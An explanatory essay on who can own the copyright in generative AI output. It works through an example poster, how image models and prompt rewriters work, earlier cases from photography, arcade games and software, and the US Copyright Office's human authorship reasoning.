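# Who owns what a generative AI model produces: the claims of AI operators, prompters and authors of training data

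## What is there to own in an AI output, and who could claim it?

Generative AI models produce text, images, music, video and computer code from written instructions. Copyright gives the author of a creative work, such as a novel, song or photograph, the exclusive right to copy, adapt and sell it for a limited time, with some exceptions. The question of whether copyright covers computer output, and who would hold the rights, predates the present wave of AI. As Elmahjub recounts in *The algorithmic muse and the public domain* (2025), the head of the US Copyright Office wondered in 1965 whether the machine had "actually conceived and executed the traditional elements of authorship". A US commission concluded in 1979 that a computer was like a camera or a typewriter, so the person using it was the author. That answer suited machines that did little without detailed instructions, but today a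 person can get a finished picture by typing one line.

Suppose a café owner wants to advertise a jazz evening. She types "poster for jazz night, autumn mood, with a fox" into a poster-making app, which shows her four posters. She picks one in which a fox in a green waistcoat plays the double bass under a street lamp while leaves blow across the cobbles. She adds the date and the café's name with the app's text tool and prints the poster.

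A small software firm made the app, but it has no image model of its own and pays a large AI company for access to one. The AI company is the operator, the company that runs a generative model and offers it to others. The software firm is the deployer, a business that builds its own product on an operator's model. The café owner is the prompter, and the poster is the output. Her line mentions a fox and autumn but not the waistcoat, double bass, street lamp or cobbles, and most of the dispute over ownership is about where those details came from.

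### Where the poster comes from

The operator of an image model begins with training data, a very large number of pictures with captions. Photographers, illustrators and designers made most of the pictures. The operator's staff, or the people who compiled the datasets they use, decided what to include and how to format it. In *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann divide the making and use of generative AI into eight stages, from the original creative works to the finished output, and find that people make choices with legal consequences throughout.

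Training then sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns a prompt into an output. Abdulrahman, Poupart and Kothawade (2026), in *Rewriting Without a Rewriter*, describe a method that many current image models use, flow matching. The computer takes a training picture x₀, in the form of a list of numbers, and an equally long list of random numbers ε, the noise. It blends them:

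x_σ = (1 − σ)·x₀ + σ·ε

Here σ runs from 0, the clean picture, to 1, pure noise. The model receives the blend, the value of σ and the caption, and has to predict ε − x₀, the direction from the picture to the noise. If one number in the picture is 0.8 and its noise is −0.4, the blend at σ = 0.5 is 0.2 and the right prediction is −1.2. When the prediction is off, the training procedure shifts the weights a little. A well-trained model can then run the process backwards. From 0.2, a step to σ = 0 adds (0 − 0.5) × (−1.2) = 0.6 and recovers the original 0.8. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise with no original underneath and takes a series of such steps, while the prompt steers each one. The engineers choose the data, the network design and the procedure, but not the individual weights or the pixels of a future poster.

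Operators usually adjust the weights further using human ratings. Lee and colleagues describe companies that hire contractors, whose workers label outputs "good" or "bad" under the company's guidance. An algorithm then shifts the model towards the kind of output the workers preferred. Some of the poster's general polish may come more from those workers' taste than from anyone else's.

The café owner's prompt may not reach the image model as she wrote it. The deployer's app can add instructions that she never sees, for example to leave room for a headline. A language model may then rewrite the whole prompt. OpenAI tells developers that its main model automatically revises prompts for its image tool. In an example from its documentation, the original request is for a gray tabby cat hugging "an otter with an orange scarf". The revised version puts the scarf on the otter, makes both animals "cute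 and friendly" and asks for "a warm, heartwarming style", although the request specified no style. *Lens* (2026), a paper on another image model, reproduces the instructions for its rewriter, which must keep everything the user explicitly described but "may add reasonable visual details", which could include a waistcoat on a fox.

Abdulrahman and colleagues used a prompt rewriter that expanded "a cherry tree in winter" into a scene with bare branches, light snow, a quiet landscape and possibly an overcast sky. They then trained the part of the image model that reads prompts to supply such details itself, and it did as well as the separate rewriter on prompts that only needed more detail. This design produces no rewritten prompt, so nobody can read what the system added to the person's request.

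The seed, a number that fixes the random choices in one run of a model, brings chance into the output. In image models it sets the starting noise, which Midjourney's help page *Seeds* compares to television static. Midjourney picks a whole number between 0 and 4,294,967,295 at random for each request unless the user sets one. Adobe's *Understanding Firefly API Seeds* explains that computer programs are deterministic, so when everything else stays the same, changing the seed is what makes the pictures differ. Elmahjub stresses that one change of seed can send an image in an unforeseen direction, whereas Midjourney tells users that the seed affects the final image less than the prompt or the model version does. Both can be true if a new seed tends to rearrange a scene and a new prompt tends to replace it. Either way, the café owner did not choose the number and could not have foreseen its effect.

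The café owner's last contribution was to choose one of four candidate images, the typical number per request in image apps according to Lee and colleagues. The U.S. Copyright Office (2026) describes the same kind of choice in its court brief against the artist Jason Allen, who wants to register an image he made with Midjourney. It says the system generated an array of images and Allen "selected his favorite among the results". The lettering on the poster is different because the café owner wrote the words and placed them herself.

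The Office had already done a similar exercise with a prompt for an image of a cat. According to the Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*, the image contained what the prompt specified, but the prompt had not specified the cat's breed, colouring, pose or facial expression, the clothes under its robe, or a stray human hand that also appeared.

Chatbots follow much the same steps to produce text. The model predicts which words or word fragments are likely to come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Because the choice usually involves some randomness, one prompt can produce many different essays.

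### Data, weights, software and output

An operator can own a great deal without owning the poster, because copyright treats each asset in the chain separately.

Each protected work in the training data belongs to its author or to whoever has acquired the rights. Some of the data belongs to nobody, and Lee and colleagues give recordings of birdsong as an example. A dataset may also have its own copyright as a compilation if someone selected or arranged its contents in an original way. Lee and colleagues contrast Shutterstock's carefully selected sets of images with Harvard Law School's collection of American case law, which is meant to include everything and so leaves little room for creative selection.

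The weights are the hardest case. If a developer applies a standard algorithm to an existing dataset, Lee and colleagues think the result probably contains no creative choice that copyright could protect. Curating the data specially for the model, or tuning the model towards particular kinds of output, might involve such a choice. They lean towards classing the resulting model as a derivative work of its training data, meaning a new version of existing works, like a translation of a novel. Many developers evidently believe that copyright can protect weights, since they release them under licences that make sense only if it does.

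The software around the model is the easy case, because US copyright law protects code as a literary work, though not the algorithms and methods the code carries out.

Copyright in the app's code, or any copyright in the model's weights, does not by itself determine who owns the output, in this case the fox.

### What copyright protects, and whom

Copyright protects expression, not ideas. A fox playing jazz in autumn is an idea, so any rival café may put one on its own poster. A particular drawing of that fox, with its line, colour and composition, is expression. Most one-line prompts get no copyright, because of this principle and a rule against protecting short phrases. Lee and colleagues consider "scary lighthouse" too short to be copyrighted, though a prompt of hundreds of words may well qualify as a text in its own right.

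Expression also has to be original. In the United States this means that the author created the work independently and with "at least some minimal degree of creativity", as the Supreme Court put it in its 1991 *Feist* decision, which found that an alphabetical telephone directory failed the test. Effort does not make a work original, and Lee and colleagues apply this point to computing, where an unoriginal result stays unoriginal however complicated or computationally intense the process was. An operator therefore cannot base a copyright claim on the cost of training alone. European Union law requires the "author's own intellectual creation", which reflects the author's personality and "free and creative choices". The Court of Justice of the European Union (2025), in *Copyright protection for utilitarian objects is subject to the same requirements*, applied this standard to furniture, so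 an advertising poster does not have to meet a higher standard because it is useful.

Copyright protection is narrow where an author had few real choices. Lawyers call this thin copyright, and it protects against little more than near-exact copying. The usual example is a plain product photograph. The café owner might have thin copyright in her arrangement of the date and name on her poster, but that would not give her any right over the fox.

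US law also requires a human author. Courts have rejected a claim on behalf of a monkey that took photographs, and Lee and colleagues write that supernatural beings cannot be authors either.

Authorship and ownership are distinct, although they usually start with the same party. The author is normally the first owner and can then assign the copyright, meaning transfer it to someone else by contract. For a work made for hire, US law treats the employer, or in some cases the party that commissioned the work, as the author from the outset. An assignment transfers only the rights the assignor holds. If the operator's terms of service assign "all rights in the output" to the café owner, but the operator never had any, the assignment gives her nothing to enforce against a rival who copies her poster.

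### Who could claim the poster

Lawyers and scholars have proposed nearly everyone in the chain, and also no one.

- The operator. *Examining the Challenges of Intellectual Property in AI-Generated Productions* (2026) sets out the view that the company which designed and trained a model should own what comes out of it, because it played the main financial and technical role. The view has most pull where the user did little. Elmahjub describes a variant in which the AI system counts as the author and a legal stand-in holds the title.
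- The deployer. Its claim rests on the hidden instructions and the design of the app. Lee and colleagues cite Draw Things, an app that suggests a long, ornate prompt of its own. A user who merely taps "Generate" has contributed no authorship, and if anyone can claim the result, they argue, it is the app's creators.
- The prompter. The café owner had the idea, caused the poster to exist and chose it from four. Many companies that offer image and text generation also have no interest in asserting copyright over outputs, and Lee and colleagues note that courts often take account of such business practice. UK law has a rule for computer-generated works, those with no human author, which names as author the person who made "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work". That could describe her, but it could also describe the deployer or the operator.
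- Several of them jointly. Each supplied something. US law, however, expects joint authors to intend to merge their contributions into a single work, and the café owner and the operator's engineers have never heard of each other.
- The authors of the training data. If the fox closely matches one illustrator's fox, the poster is a copy or an adaptation, and the illustrator's existing rights reach it. Some go further and claim a share in outputs that resemble no particular work.
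- Nobody. The poster's image is then in the public domain: no one owns it, and the rival café may copy it.
- The holder of a new kind of right. A legislature could protect outputs outside copyright, as the EU does for investment in databases. The U.S. Copyright Office (2025), in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2*, saw no need for new legislation.

At the end of 2026, nobody usually owns the copyright in a poster like this one in the United States. The Supreme Court declined to hear *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in March, which left the human authorship requirement in place (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). The Copyright Office holds that prompts alone do not make a person an author, a position that Allen and others are contesting in court. EU law also requires a human creator. The United Kingdom's rule on computer-generated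 works could give the poster an owner, if it covers generative AI.

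## Does the maker of a tool own what is made with it?

People who reject an operator's claim often start from the idea that a generative model is a tool. A pen maker doesn't own the letters people write with its pens. Microsoft keeps the copyright in Word, but customers own the novels they type in it. If an image model is a tool in this sense, its operator has no right to the café owner's fox.

People often use the same comparison to argue that the user is an author. The economist Joshua Gans, in *The US Copyright Office is Anti-Prompt* (2025), calls AI "a tool like a camera or a typewriter" and would give full copyright to anyone who creates something with it. Jason Allen compares Midjourney to a camera for the same reason. But the toolmaker may have no claim whether or not the user has one. In 2001, a New York court found that neither the owner of a computer program nor the man who typed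 queries into it had copyright in its output.

### Cameras, typewriters and a newspaper prize game

In *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v. Sarony* (1884), the US Supreme Court considered whether a photograph could have an author. The company had printed 85,000 copies of photographer Napoleon Sarony's portrait of Oscar Wilde without permission, and it argued that a photograph had no author because it was a mechanical record of what was in front of the lens. The Court noted that the first Congress had protected maps and charts, listing them ahead of books, so the "writings" in the Constitution had always included more than words (opinion reprinted in Picker 2022, *Copyright*). It found that the portrait expressed Sarony's own "original intellectual conceptions", because he had posed Wilde, chosen the costume and arranged the light, and it upheld a $610 judgment against the company.

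Ginsburg and Budiardjo, in *Authors and Machines* (2019), a study of copyright in machine-made works, point out that someone else operated the camera and did not become the author. Authorship depended on whose plan the picture carried out. The firm that built the camera played no part in the case.

Congress later set up the National Commission on New Technological Uses of Copyrighted Works (CONTU) to advise it on computers. The commission's report, dated 1978 and published the next year, compared the computer with a camera or typewriter. It described computers as inert tools and did not work out what should happen if the machine supplied more of the work. Boyden (2016), in *Emergent Works*, recounts that the commission thought this "too speculative to consider" given the technology of the time. In 1986 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment disputed that computers were inert tools. It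 warned that if machines were co-creators in any sense, existing law might not easily sort out the rights of programmers and users.

An English court considered the question in 1985, in *Express Newspapers v. Liverpool Daily Post*. The *Daily Express* had printed five-by-five grids of letters for a competition called "Millionaire of the Month". Rival papers reprinted the grids and argued that they had no human author, and therefore no copyright, because a computer had prepared the letters. Mr Justice Whitford rejected this argument, saying the computer was "no more than a tool". He thought calling it the author was like calling a pen the author of what somebody writes.

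Whitford treated the computer as a mere tool, but the person he credited was the programmer. The case would not help an AI operator much, because the programmer wrote his instructions to produce those particular grids. Whitford did not have to choose between a company that builds a general-purpose system and someone else who types a request into it.

### Arcade games

Operators have better precedents in the American video-game cases of the early 1980s, where companies kept the copyright in screens that players had helped produce.

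*Scramble* was a coin-operated game in which the player flew a spaceship over mountains and missile bases. The Japanese company Konami developed it, and Stern Electronics sold about 10,000 machines in North and South America in two months, at around $2,000 each. Another company, Omni, then sold a nearly identical machine for several hundred dollars less. Konami had registered the game's sights and sounds as an audiovisual work, with videotapes of the game as the deposit. It had not relied on copyright in the program, because a rival could write a new program that drew the same screen. The federal appeals ruling in the dispute, the Second Circuit's *Stern Electronics, Inc. v. Kaufman* (1982), gives the example of a program that must display a 4, which can either add 2 and 2 or subtract 3 from 7.

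Omni argued that the screen was neither fixed nor original, because each player flies differently and no two games look the same. According to Patent Arcade's *Stern Elec. v. Kaufman*, the judges rejected this because the spaceship, enemy craft, fuel depots and sound of falling bombs stayed the same however anyone played, and this repeated material was enough for copyright. Patent Arcade's *Williams Elec. v. Artic Int'l* reports that another appeals court rejected a bolder argument in the same year, that the player was a co-author of the screen.

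The passage most favourable to operators comes from the Seventh Circuit's decision in *Midway Mfg. Co. v. Artic International, Inc.* (1983), which concerned copies of *Pac-Man* and a speeded-up version of *Galaxian*. The court asked whether the player's creative effort was close enough to writing or painting to make each game the player's work. It conceded that playing was a little like arranging the words of a dictionary into sentences, but decided that it was more like changing channels on a television. It reasoned that the player cannot create whatever sequence he wants. He chooses from what is stored in the game's memory, and the game "in effect writes the sentences and paints the painting for him". An English court later took a similarly low view of the player's contribution in *Nova v. Mazooma*.

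The café owner can be compared to the player, since she typed a few words and picked one of the four paintings the system made. But the defendants in *Stern* and *Midway* were rival manufacturers, so neither court had to decide what a player could do with a recording of his own game.

### The lion's share of the work

Some later cases concern programs that produce something for the user to keep, which is closer to what an image model does. Lawyers took the phrase "the lion's share" from these cases, the first of which involved a bestseller about hidden messages in the Bible.

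Believers in the "Bible code" look for words whose letters are evenly spaced in the Hebrew text. The name Yitzhak Rabin, for instance, appears if the reader takes every 4,772nd letter from the right starting point. Yochanan Spielberg wrote a program that finds such words and lays out the surrounding text as a grid, where nearby words cross them as in a crossword. The journalist Michael Drosnin bought a copy and printed about 100 of its grids in *The Bible Code*, and Spielberg's company, Torah Soft, sued.

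In *Torah Soft Ltd. v. Drosnin* (2001), Drosnin argued that he was the author of the printouts because he had typed the queries. The judge in the Southern District of New York rejected this. She noted that the same query always produced the same matrix, and that Drosnin had typed no more than a word or phrase each time, which was too little to be original. She contrasted this with computer art programs, whose users often supply "the lion's share of the creativity", whereas here the software did most of the work and the user's part was marginal.

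The judge held that the user was not the author of the matrices, but Torah Soft still lost because nothing in them was both copyrightable and Torah Soft's own contribution. The text was the Hebrew Bible, which is in the public domain. Spielberg had replaced some letters in the names of God with symbols, to satisfy a religious rule against deleting them, but these changes were functional. He had consulted scholars about disputed readings, but copyright does not protect effort. The grid was a stock format and the search algorithm was a method, and copyright protects neither.

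Sixteen years later, *Design Data Corporation v. Unigate Enterprise, Inc* (2017) brought the idea before the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, where many AI companies have their offices. Design Data sold a program that turns a user's data and the building codes into drawings of steel parts. A contractor in China ran an unauthorised copy and sent the drawings to a California firm, Unigate, which sold them to American customers. The court noted authority for extending a program's copyright to its output if the program does the lion's share of the work and the user's role is so marginal that the output "reflects the program's contents". It assumed, "without deciding", that this was correct. Design Data had produced no evidence that its program met the condition, so it lost on the drawings.

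Rearden, the owner of MOVA Contour, made the most ambitious attempt to argue that a program's owner can own its output. MOVA records an actor's face frame by frame and turns the recording into a three-dimensional file, which animators can apply to a different face. Rearden said that a contractor had used MOVA without permission on films including *Beauty and the Beast* and *Deadpool*. It claimed copyright in the output and in the characters that animators derived from it, arguing that it was the author because its program performed substantially all the operations. The judge said this was not enough, since "all computer programs take inputs and turn them into outputs". Rearden had to show that MOVA did the lion's share of the *creativity*, and the actors and directors had plainly contributed a good deal. Midpage's *Rearden LLC v. Walt Disney* records that the court dismissed the copyright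 claims without prejudice, which left Rearden free to try again.

Rearden also claimed the output over Thanos, the villain of two *Avengers* films, whose face the contractor had modelled on the actor Josh Brolin. Loeb & Loeb's *Rearden LLC v. TWDC Enterprises 18 Corp* (2023) reports that this claim failed again, partly because Rearden admitted that the directors supplied the lion's share of the creativity. Rearden did better when it sued over the use of the software. Courthouse News reports that in December 2023 a jury awarded it $250,638 in damages for *Beauty and the Beast* and found that $345,098 of Disney's profits came from the infringement. Rearden had sought as much as $38 million. The case then went to appeal.

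The move from "work" to "creativity" matters for AI. An image model does nearly all the work on a poster, if work means calculation. But in a legal system that recognises only human authors, a program can supply most of the creativity only in the sense that its programmers did, and their creativity has to be visible in the result.

### Painting machines and their designers

Ginsburg, a copyright professor at Columbia Law School, and Budiardjo, then a recent graduate, tried to work out when a program's output reflects its programmer's creativity. In their account, an author conceives the work by forming a detailed creative plan for it, and executes it by controlling the process that gives the plan concrete form. An author may use helpers. The sculptor Alexander Calder relied on welders to build his largest pieces and was still the sole author of those works.

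Ginsburg and Budiardjo then sort machines by whose creative choices show up in the output. The output of an ordinary tool, such as a camera or a word processor, reflects its user's choices. The output of a fully generative machine reflects only its designer's choices, while that of a partially generative machine combines the choices of both.

Ginsburg and Budiardjo's main example of a fully generative machine is AARON, a painting program by the artist Harold Cohen. Cohen taught it how to mix colours and how human bodies fit together, then left it running while he slept. In the morning he would look through about 150 new images and decide which to print. He could not have described any of them in advance. On their theory he was the author of every one, including those he threw away, because everything expressive in them came from his plan. They compare him with a wildlife photographer who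 leaves a camera on a timer.

They show that the theory has some odd consequences. Cohen died in 2016, and US copyright lasts for 70 years after the author's death, so a painting AARON produced in 2066 would have 20 years of protection and one from 2087 would have none.

A designer does not lose authorship because someone else presses the button or chooses the settings. JukeDeck, a music service built on neural networks, let users select a genre, tempo, instruments and length. Ginsburg and Budiardjo consider a version that offers only classical, rock and jazz, which they describe as three machines in one box, with a user who merely decides which to switch on. In their view, the designer is the sole author of the music, and would still be if the service added more options of this kind.

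Ginsburg and Budiardjo propose a test for when the user starts to matter. They ask whether the designer, when building the machine, could have anticipated what the user would do to complete the work. They don't ask whether the designer actually did, since designers could always claim afterwards that they had expected a particular result. The makers of *Pac-Man* and *Tetris* pass this test. The makers of *Minecraft* do not, because players build cathedrals and starships that no one at the company could have foreseen. Ginsburg and Budiardjo also use *Minecraft* to argue against the idea that a company owns whatever its software already contains, since every block in a *Minecraft* mansion was in the game beforehand, just as every letter of a novel was in Word.

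If the designer fails the test, the user is the author only if they controlled the execution. Someone who pastes an essay into Google Translate chooses the text but has no influence on how it is translated, while Google's engineers control how the system translates but don't know what the essay is about. Ginsburg and Budiardjo conclude that the translation has no author. They take a similar view of people who use a general-purpose drawing machine. A user who tells it to "Draw me a sheep", as the Little Prince tells the pilot in Saint-Exupéry's story, has supplied an idea but executed nothing.

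They concede that their test may be hard to apply, and they wrote before text-to-image models became popular. Even so, theirs is the most careful argument available for treating a machine's designer as the author of its output.

### The fox

The game precedents fit the poster poorly. Konami could give the Copyright Office a videotape of *Scramble* because its staff had already drawn the spaceship, but nobody at the operator had drawn a fox with a double bass. The *Midway* judges imagined a player picking sequences from a circuit board. A model's weights are not a collection that a customer picks from in this way, leaving aside any training pictures the model has memorised. York University's *Hollywood Lawsuit May Have Blockbuster Results*, discussing Rearden's case, also distinguishes a game, whose display is an end in itself, from a production program, which makes material for further works.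 The café owner wanted such material, since she meant to put her lettering on it.

An operator could answer with *Torah Soft*, where the matrices did not exist in advance either. The judge treated them as fixed because the same query always gave the same matrix, and an image model may likewise give the same picture if the prompt, the seed and everything else stay the same. But that reasoning goes too far, because Midjourney has more than four billion possible seeds, and its operator would own more than four billion pictures for each prompt anyone might type, nearly all of which no one will ever see. The argument also covers only whether a work is fixed, and the work still needs an author.

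The operator's argument that its system did the lion's share of the work at first looks strong. The café owner's prompt was nine words long, about the scale of Drosnin's queries, and the system supplied the waistcoat, the street lamp and the cobbles. A prompt rewriter makes her share smaller still. Unlike in *Rearden*, no director or actor shaped the result. A court could well find her part marginal.

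The operator must then point to expression in the poster that its own people created, and this is the step at which Torah Soft lost. The operator's code is protected, but none of it appears in the picture. Much of what the model learned about foxes and autumn streets came from other people's pictures, as Torah Soft's text came from the Bible. The operator's staff may have chosen the training pictures creatively, and that might earn a copyright in the collection, but it would be a stretch to find that creativity in one fox's waistcoat. The human raters who tuned the model have a slightly better case, because their preferences may show in the poster's polish, but a general preference for polished pictures is closer to a style than to a particular expression.

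Ginsburg and Budiardjo's theory is more favorable to the operator here. They count training a model as a way of controlling its output, even if the output surprises the designer. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Can Machines Be Authors?* (2019) takes the opposite view. It argues that a system that learns and changes by itself breaks the causal link between the output and both the coder and the user, which is a reason to put the output in the public domain. Ginsburg and Budiardjo are more convincing, because an engineer who cannot predict a result has still helped to cause it, just as photographers are often surprised by their own pictures.

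But causing a picture is far from planning it, which weakens the comparison with AARON. Cohen set out to make paintings of a certain kind and programmed AARON to make them, whereas the operator's engineers set out to make a system that would draw anything for anyone. This difference matters under Ginsburg and Budiardjo's test, because an open text box lets the user ask for things that no designer could have listed beforehand. The operator can reply that "fox", "jazz" and "autumn" are bare ideas, no more creative than choosing a genre on JukeDeck, but JukeDeck's designers wrote the menu and knew every item on it. The café owner's request is closer to the essay that someone pastes into Google Translate, so the operator lacks the conception. The café owner lacks the execution, because she influenced what the system drew but had almost no say in how. They never collaborated, so they cannot be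 joint authors either, and on this theory the fox picture has no author.

Perritt, in *Copyright for Robots?* (2023), reaches the same conclusion on economic grounds. He would leave the output unprotected where the user's instructions are too slight to be original, because a copier takes advantage of hardly any effort by the user. He thinks companies that invest in the systems have other ways to protect themselves.

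An operator would have a better claim to some other posters. If its own artists had drawn a cartoon fox and the service placed the fox in every picture, the operator would own the character wherever it appeared, as Konami owned the spaceship. A service that replaced the text box with buttons for the occasion, the animal and the season would resemble JukeDeck, and Ginsburg and Budiardjo's reasoning could give its designers authorship of every poster. That would help the operator only if it had built the buttons itself. In the café owner's case, a separate software firm made the app. If that firm had added the buttons, its choices would be another human contribution that the operator could not have anticipated when it trained the model.

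## Is a generative model a slot machine whose results nobody authors?

On Ginsburg and Budiardjo's theory, the fox picture has no author. People who compare a generative model to a slot machine reach the same conclusion by pointing to chance. A slot machine with three reels of 20 symbols each has 8,000 possible lines. The casino sets the odds and the player pulls the lever, but neither picks the line that comes up. The operator sets a model's odds by training it, which makes some foxes more likely than others, and the café owner pulls the lever by sending her prompt. The seed determines the rest, so nobody chooses the green waistcoat.

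Gambling comparisons came up often when the US Copyright Office asked the public about AI in 2023. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, likened repeated prompting to "spinning a roulette wheel with infinite possibilities". The Kernochan Center, a copyright research centre at Columbia Law School, compared each prompt to a new roll of the dice. The Copyright Office used the dice comparison in its January 2025 report, describing people who keep revising their prompts as "re-rolling".

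### How the Copyright Office got to the dice

The Office starts from disputes between people who commission works and people who make them. In *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid*, a charity thought of a sculpture and asked an artist to make it. The Supreme Court found in 1989 that the artist was an author, because he had sketched the design and carried it out. An appeals court in the same dispute had treated the charity's detailed suggestions as mere ideas. But a customer can be the author if the other person only transcribes. In 1991 another appeals court found that a man who had asked a printer to rescale and print a collection of maps was the author, because he had directed the work in specific detail and the printer had changed nothing of substance.

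An image model does far more than transcribe, so the Office treats the prompter like the charity. It regards prompts as instructions that convey unprotected ideas, and adds that someone who hires an artist can at least oversee and understand the artist's contribution.

The Office points to the gap between what people ask for and what they get. Its cat prompt included highly detailed wood, which did not appear, and the model filled in much that the prompt left open. When the Office ran the same prompt again, it got a very different cat. Udio, a music generator, tells its users that one text describes "an infinite number of possible audio tracks". The Office thinks the prompter's claim is even weaker when the system rewrites the prompt.

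Some people revise a prompt hundreds of times, but the U.S. Copyright Office does not consider them authors for doing so. It reasons that copyright rewards originality, not effort, and that a revised prompt works the same way as the first one. Revising gives the person more results to choose from but no more control over how the system produces them.

A prompter might also claim authorship by choosing which output to keep. Under a theory called authorship by adoption, a person can become the author of an accident by deciding to keep it. The theory goes back to *Alfred Bell v. Catalda* (1951), a case about engravings of old paintings, in which the court remarked that a copyist's bad eyesight, or a shock from a clap of thunder, might produce a variation that the copyist could then adopt and copyright. The Copyright Office does not accept that adoption is enough by itself. The law professor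 Daniel Gervais gave it the example of a shopper who wants a picture of an elephant at sunset and finds one in a gallery. Finding the picture does not make the shopper its author. The copyist differs from the shopper because he was making the rest of the engraving himself.

The Office also had to explain why it registers works that depend on luck. It now says that the test of authorship is how much control a person had, and that a result nobody could predict may still qualify. *Copyrighting Generative AI Co-Creations* (Huang, Yew and Venkatasubramanian, 2025), a study of how to design AI art software, shows that the Office used to put more emphasis on prediction. In 2023 it withdrew protection from the Midjourney images in *Zarya of the Dawn*, a graphic novel by the artist Kris Kashtanova, reasoning that users could not predict what Midjourney would create. *Prompting the E-Brushes* (2024)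 connects the Office's worry about randomness to an older rule against registering the product of a machine that "operates randomly or automatically" without creative input from a person.

The Office limits its conclusion to current technology and says that prompts might one day give people enough control. It also warns that progress could instead reduce people's control, if systems do more of the prompting themselves. In January 2026 it held to its position in a brief against Jason Allen. His challenge was still before a federal court when Romano Law published *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) in July.

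### Fixing the seed

A gambler cannot repeat a winning spin, but a user can often repeat a picture. The result depends on four things:

picture = F(weights, prompt, settings, seed)

F stands for the series of ordinary arithmetic steps that turn noise into a finished image. If all four inputs stay the same, so does the image, apart from small numerical differences that can arise during computation. Midjourney therefore tells users to expect "nearly identical" images from the same seed and prompt. OpenAI describes its text models as "mostly" deterministic when the seed stays the same. Some text models also have a temperature setting that controls how much their output varies, and at zero the model always produces the most likely next piece of text.

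A company can therefore switch off the randomness or let the user control it. If the case against the prompter rested on randomness, she could answer it by typing a seed number. Huang and colleagues distinguish deterministic systems from expected outputs, which the Office had conflated. A system is deterministic if the same input always gives the same output, whereas an output is expected if the artist could foresee it. If the café owner had set the seed herself, she could have reproduced the fox as often as she liked, but the waistcoat would still have surprised her the first time. The Office's 2025 test still stands because it concerns control, but the Office's observation that identical prompts give different pictures becomes much weaker evidence.

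The formula also shows that the dice comparison fails when the café owner edits her prompt. Pressing the button again with the same prompt changes only the seed, which is like re-rolling the dice, but editing the prompt changes the odds. A green waistcoat might appear in one poster in 20 if she doesn't mention it and in nearly all of them if she does, so revising a prompt is more like loading the dice. If she keeps the seed fixed while she edits, she can see more clearly what each word does, because every picture starts from the same noise. Edward Lee's *Prompting Progress* (2024) also treats seed numbers as a means of control over image generation.

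Re-rolling gives some control too, but not much. Suppose again that a detail appears in one poster in 20. After 60 posters, the chance that the café owner has seen it is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. If she wants three such details together, and they occur independently, only one poster in 8,000 will have them all, which is as rare as one particular line on the slot machine. Any picture has far more than three details, so someone who only re-rolls can get a few right but must accept the rest. The Office's argument works better against that person than against someone who revises.

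Newer tools give users more control than a slot machine does. With inpainting, for instance, a user can mark the fox's waistcoat and have the model redraw only that area. Users can also supply their own picture. For an image called *Rose Enigma*, Kashtanova drew a mask with rosebuds by hand and gave it to a model with a short prompt asking for photorealism. The Office registered the result, but only for the human work that was "clearly perceptible" in it, such as the outline of the mask and the placement of the leaves. Kashtanova made no claim to the lighting or the three-dimensional look.

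The Office refused another applicant, Ankit Sahni, who gave an AI painting app a photograph he had taken, Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* as a model for the style, and a number for how strongly to apply that style. The Office objected that the app had determined which stylistic elements would appear, where, and in what colours. This reasoning would hold even if the app gave the same result every time.

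The law firm Perkins Coie points out that the Office accepts that tools which remove an unwanted object from a photograph merely assist the photographer, but doesn't explain why she controls how the software fills the hole any better than a prompter controls a drawing. The likely answer is that the filled patch is a small part of a picture she otherwise made. That is a reason to look at how much of the work the person and the software each supplied, and the Office could say so more plainly.

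### Painters, photographers and luck

Several people pointed out to the US Copyright Office that Jackson Pollock could not know exactly where the paint he dripped and flung would land. The Office replied that Pollock chose the colours, the number of layers, the depth of texture and the placement of each addition, and carried out these choices with his own body. National Law Review's *USCO Releases Part 2 of its Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) predicts that some readers will find this unconvincing, because many artists incorporate small accidents into their pictures and Pollock only did so more than most.

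The weakest part of the Office's reply is its appeal to the artist's body movements. Sarony did not operate the camera for his photograph of Oscar Wilde, and Calder left the welding to others. Huang and colleagues found one refusal in which the Office objected that the applicant had not painted, sketched or coloured anything, but they observe that the Office does not usually ask for physical effort. The rest of the reply is stronger. Pollock left the edges of his splashes to chance but decided nearly everything else, whereas the café owner left nearly everything on her poster to the system.

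The law professor Dan Burk, whose work Huang and colleagues discuss, requires the artist to intend the result and to foresee its general outcome. If she opens a window so that the wind will knock over a can of paint, the splash can be her expression, but if she merely forgot to shut the window, it is an accident. The café owner would do quite well on this test, since she wanted a poster of a fox on a jazz night and got one. But a "general outcome" can be so general that it is only an idea.

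Photography is a harder case for the Office, which says that copyright in a wildlife photograph rests mainly on the photographer's choice of angle, location, speed and exposure. The Illusion of More's *Comparing AI Prompts to Button-Pushing on a Camera* describes a hypothetical photographer who drops a camera from the Eiffel Tower and triggers the shutter by remote control as it falls. The camera's tumbling determines the angle, but the post considers the pictures protected because a person conceived the series and arranged the circumstances. It says this may be the closest analogy to prompting.

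It also notes that nobody trains a camera on other people's photographs. This difference matters because when a photographer leaves the angle to gravity, no one else's artistic choices determine it, so her own plan is the only creative contribution. A prompter leaves such details to a system that has learned from millions of pictures how foxes, waistcoats and lamplit streets usually look.

### How little is enough?

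Edward Lee, a professor at Chicago-Kent College of Law, wrote the fullest attack on the Office's approach, addressing its 2023 guidance before the 2025 report appeared. He argues that the Office invented several requirements: sufficient control, no random elements, prediction of the finished work and dictation of the specific results. He finds no support for them in the Constitution, the Supreme Court's decisions or the Copyright Act. The same clause of the Constitution empowers Congress to protect both "Authors" and "Inventors" in order to promote progress, yet inventors face no such restrictions and can patent something useful that they discovered by accident.

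Lee would ask only whether a person contributed minimal creativity to the origin of the work. Selecting or arranging elements that copyright does not protect could be enough. He expects many prompted works to pass easily, though not all, and he would deny copyright to works that a system generates entirely by itself. He warns that the Office's approach would exclude many photographs from copyright and that, if the courts adopted it, Congress could not relax it because it rests on the Constitution. He adds that the burden would fall on American creators, since foreign works are exempt from the registration requirement.

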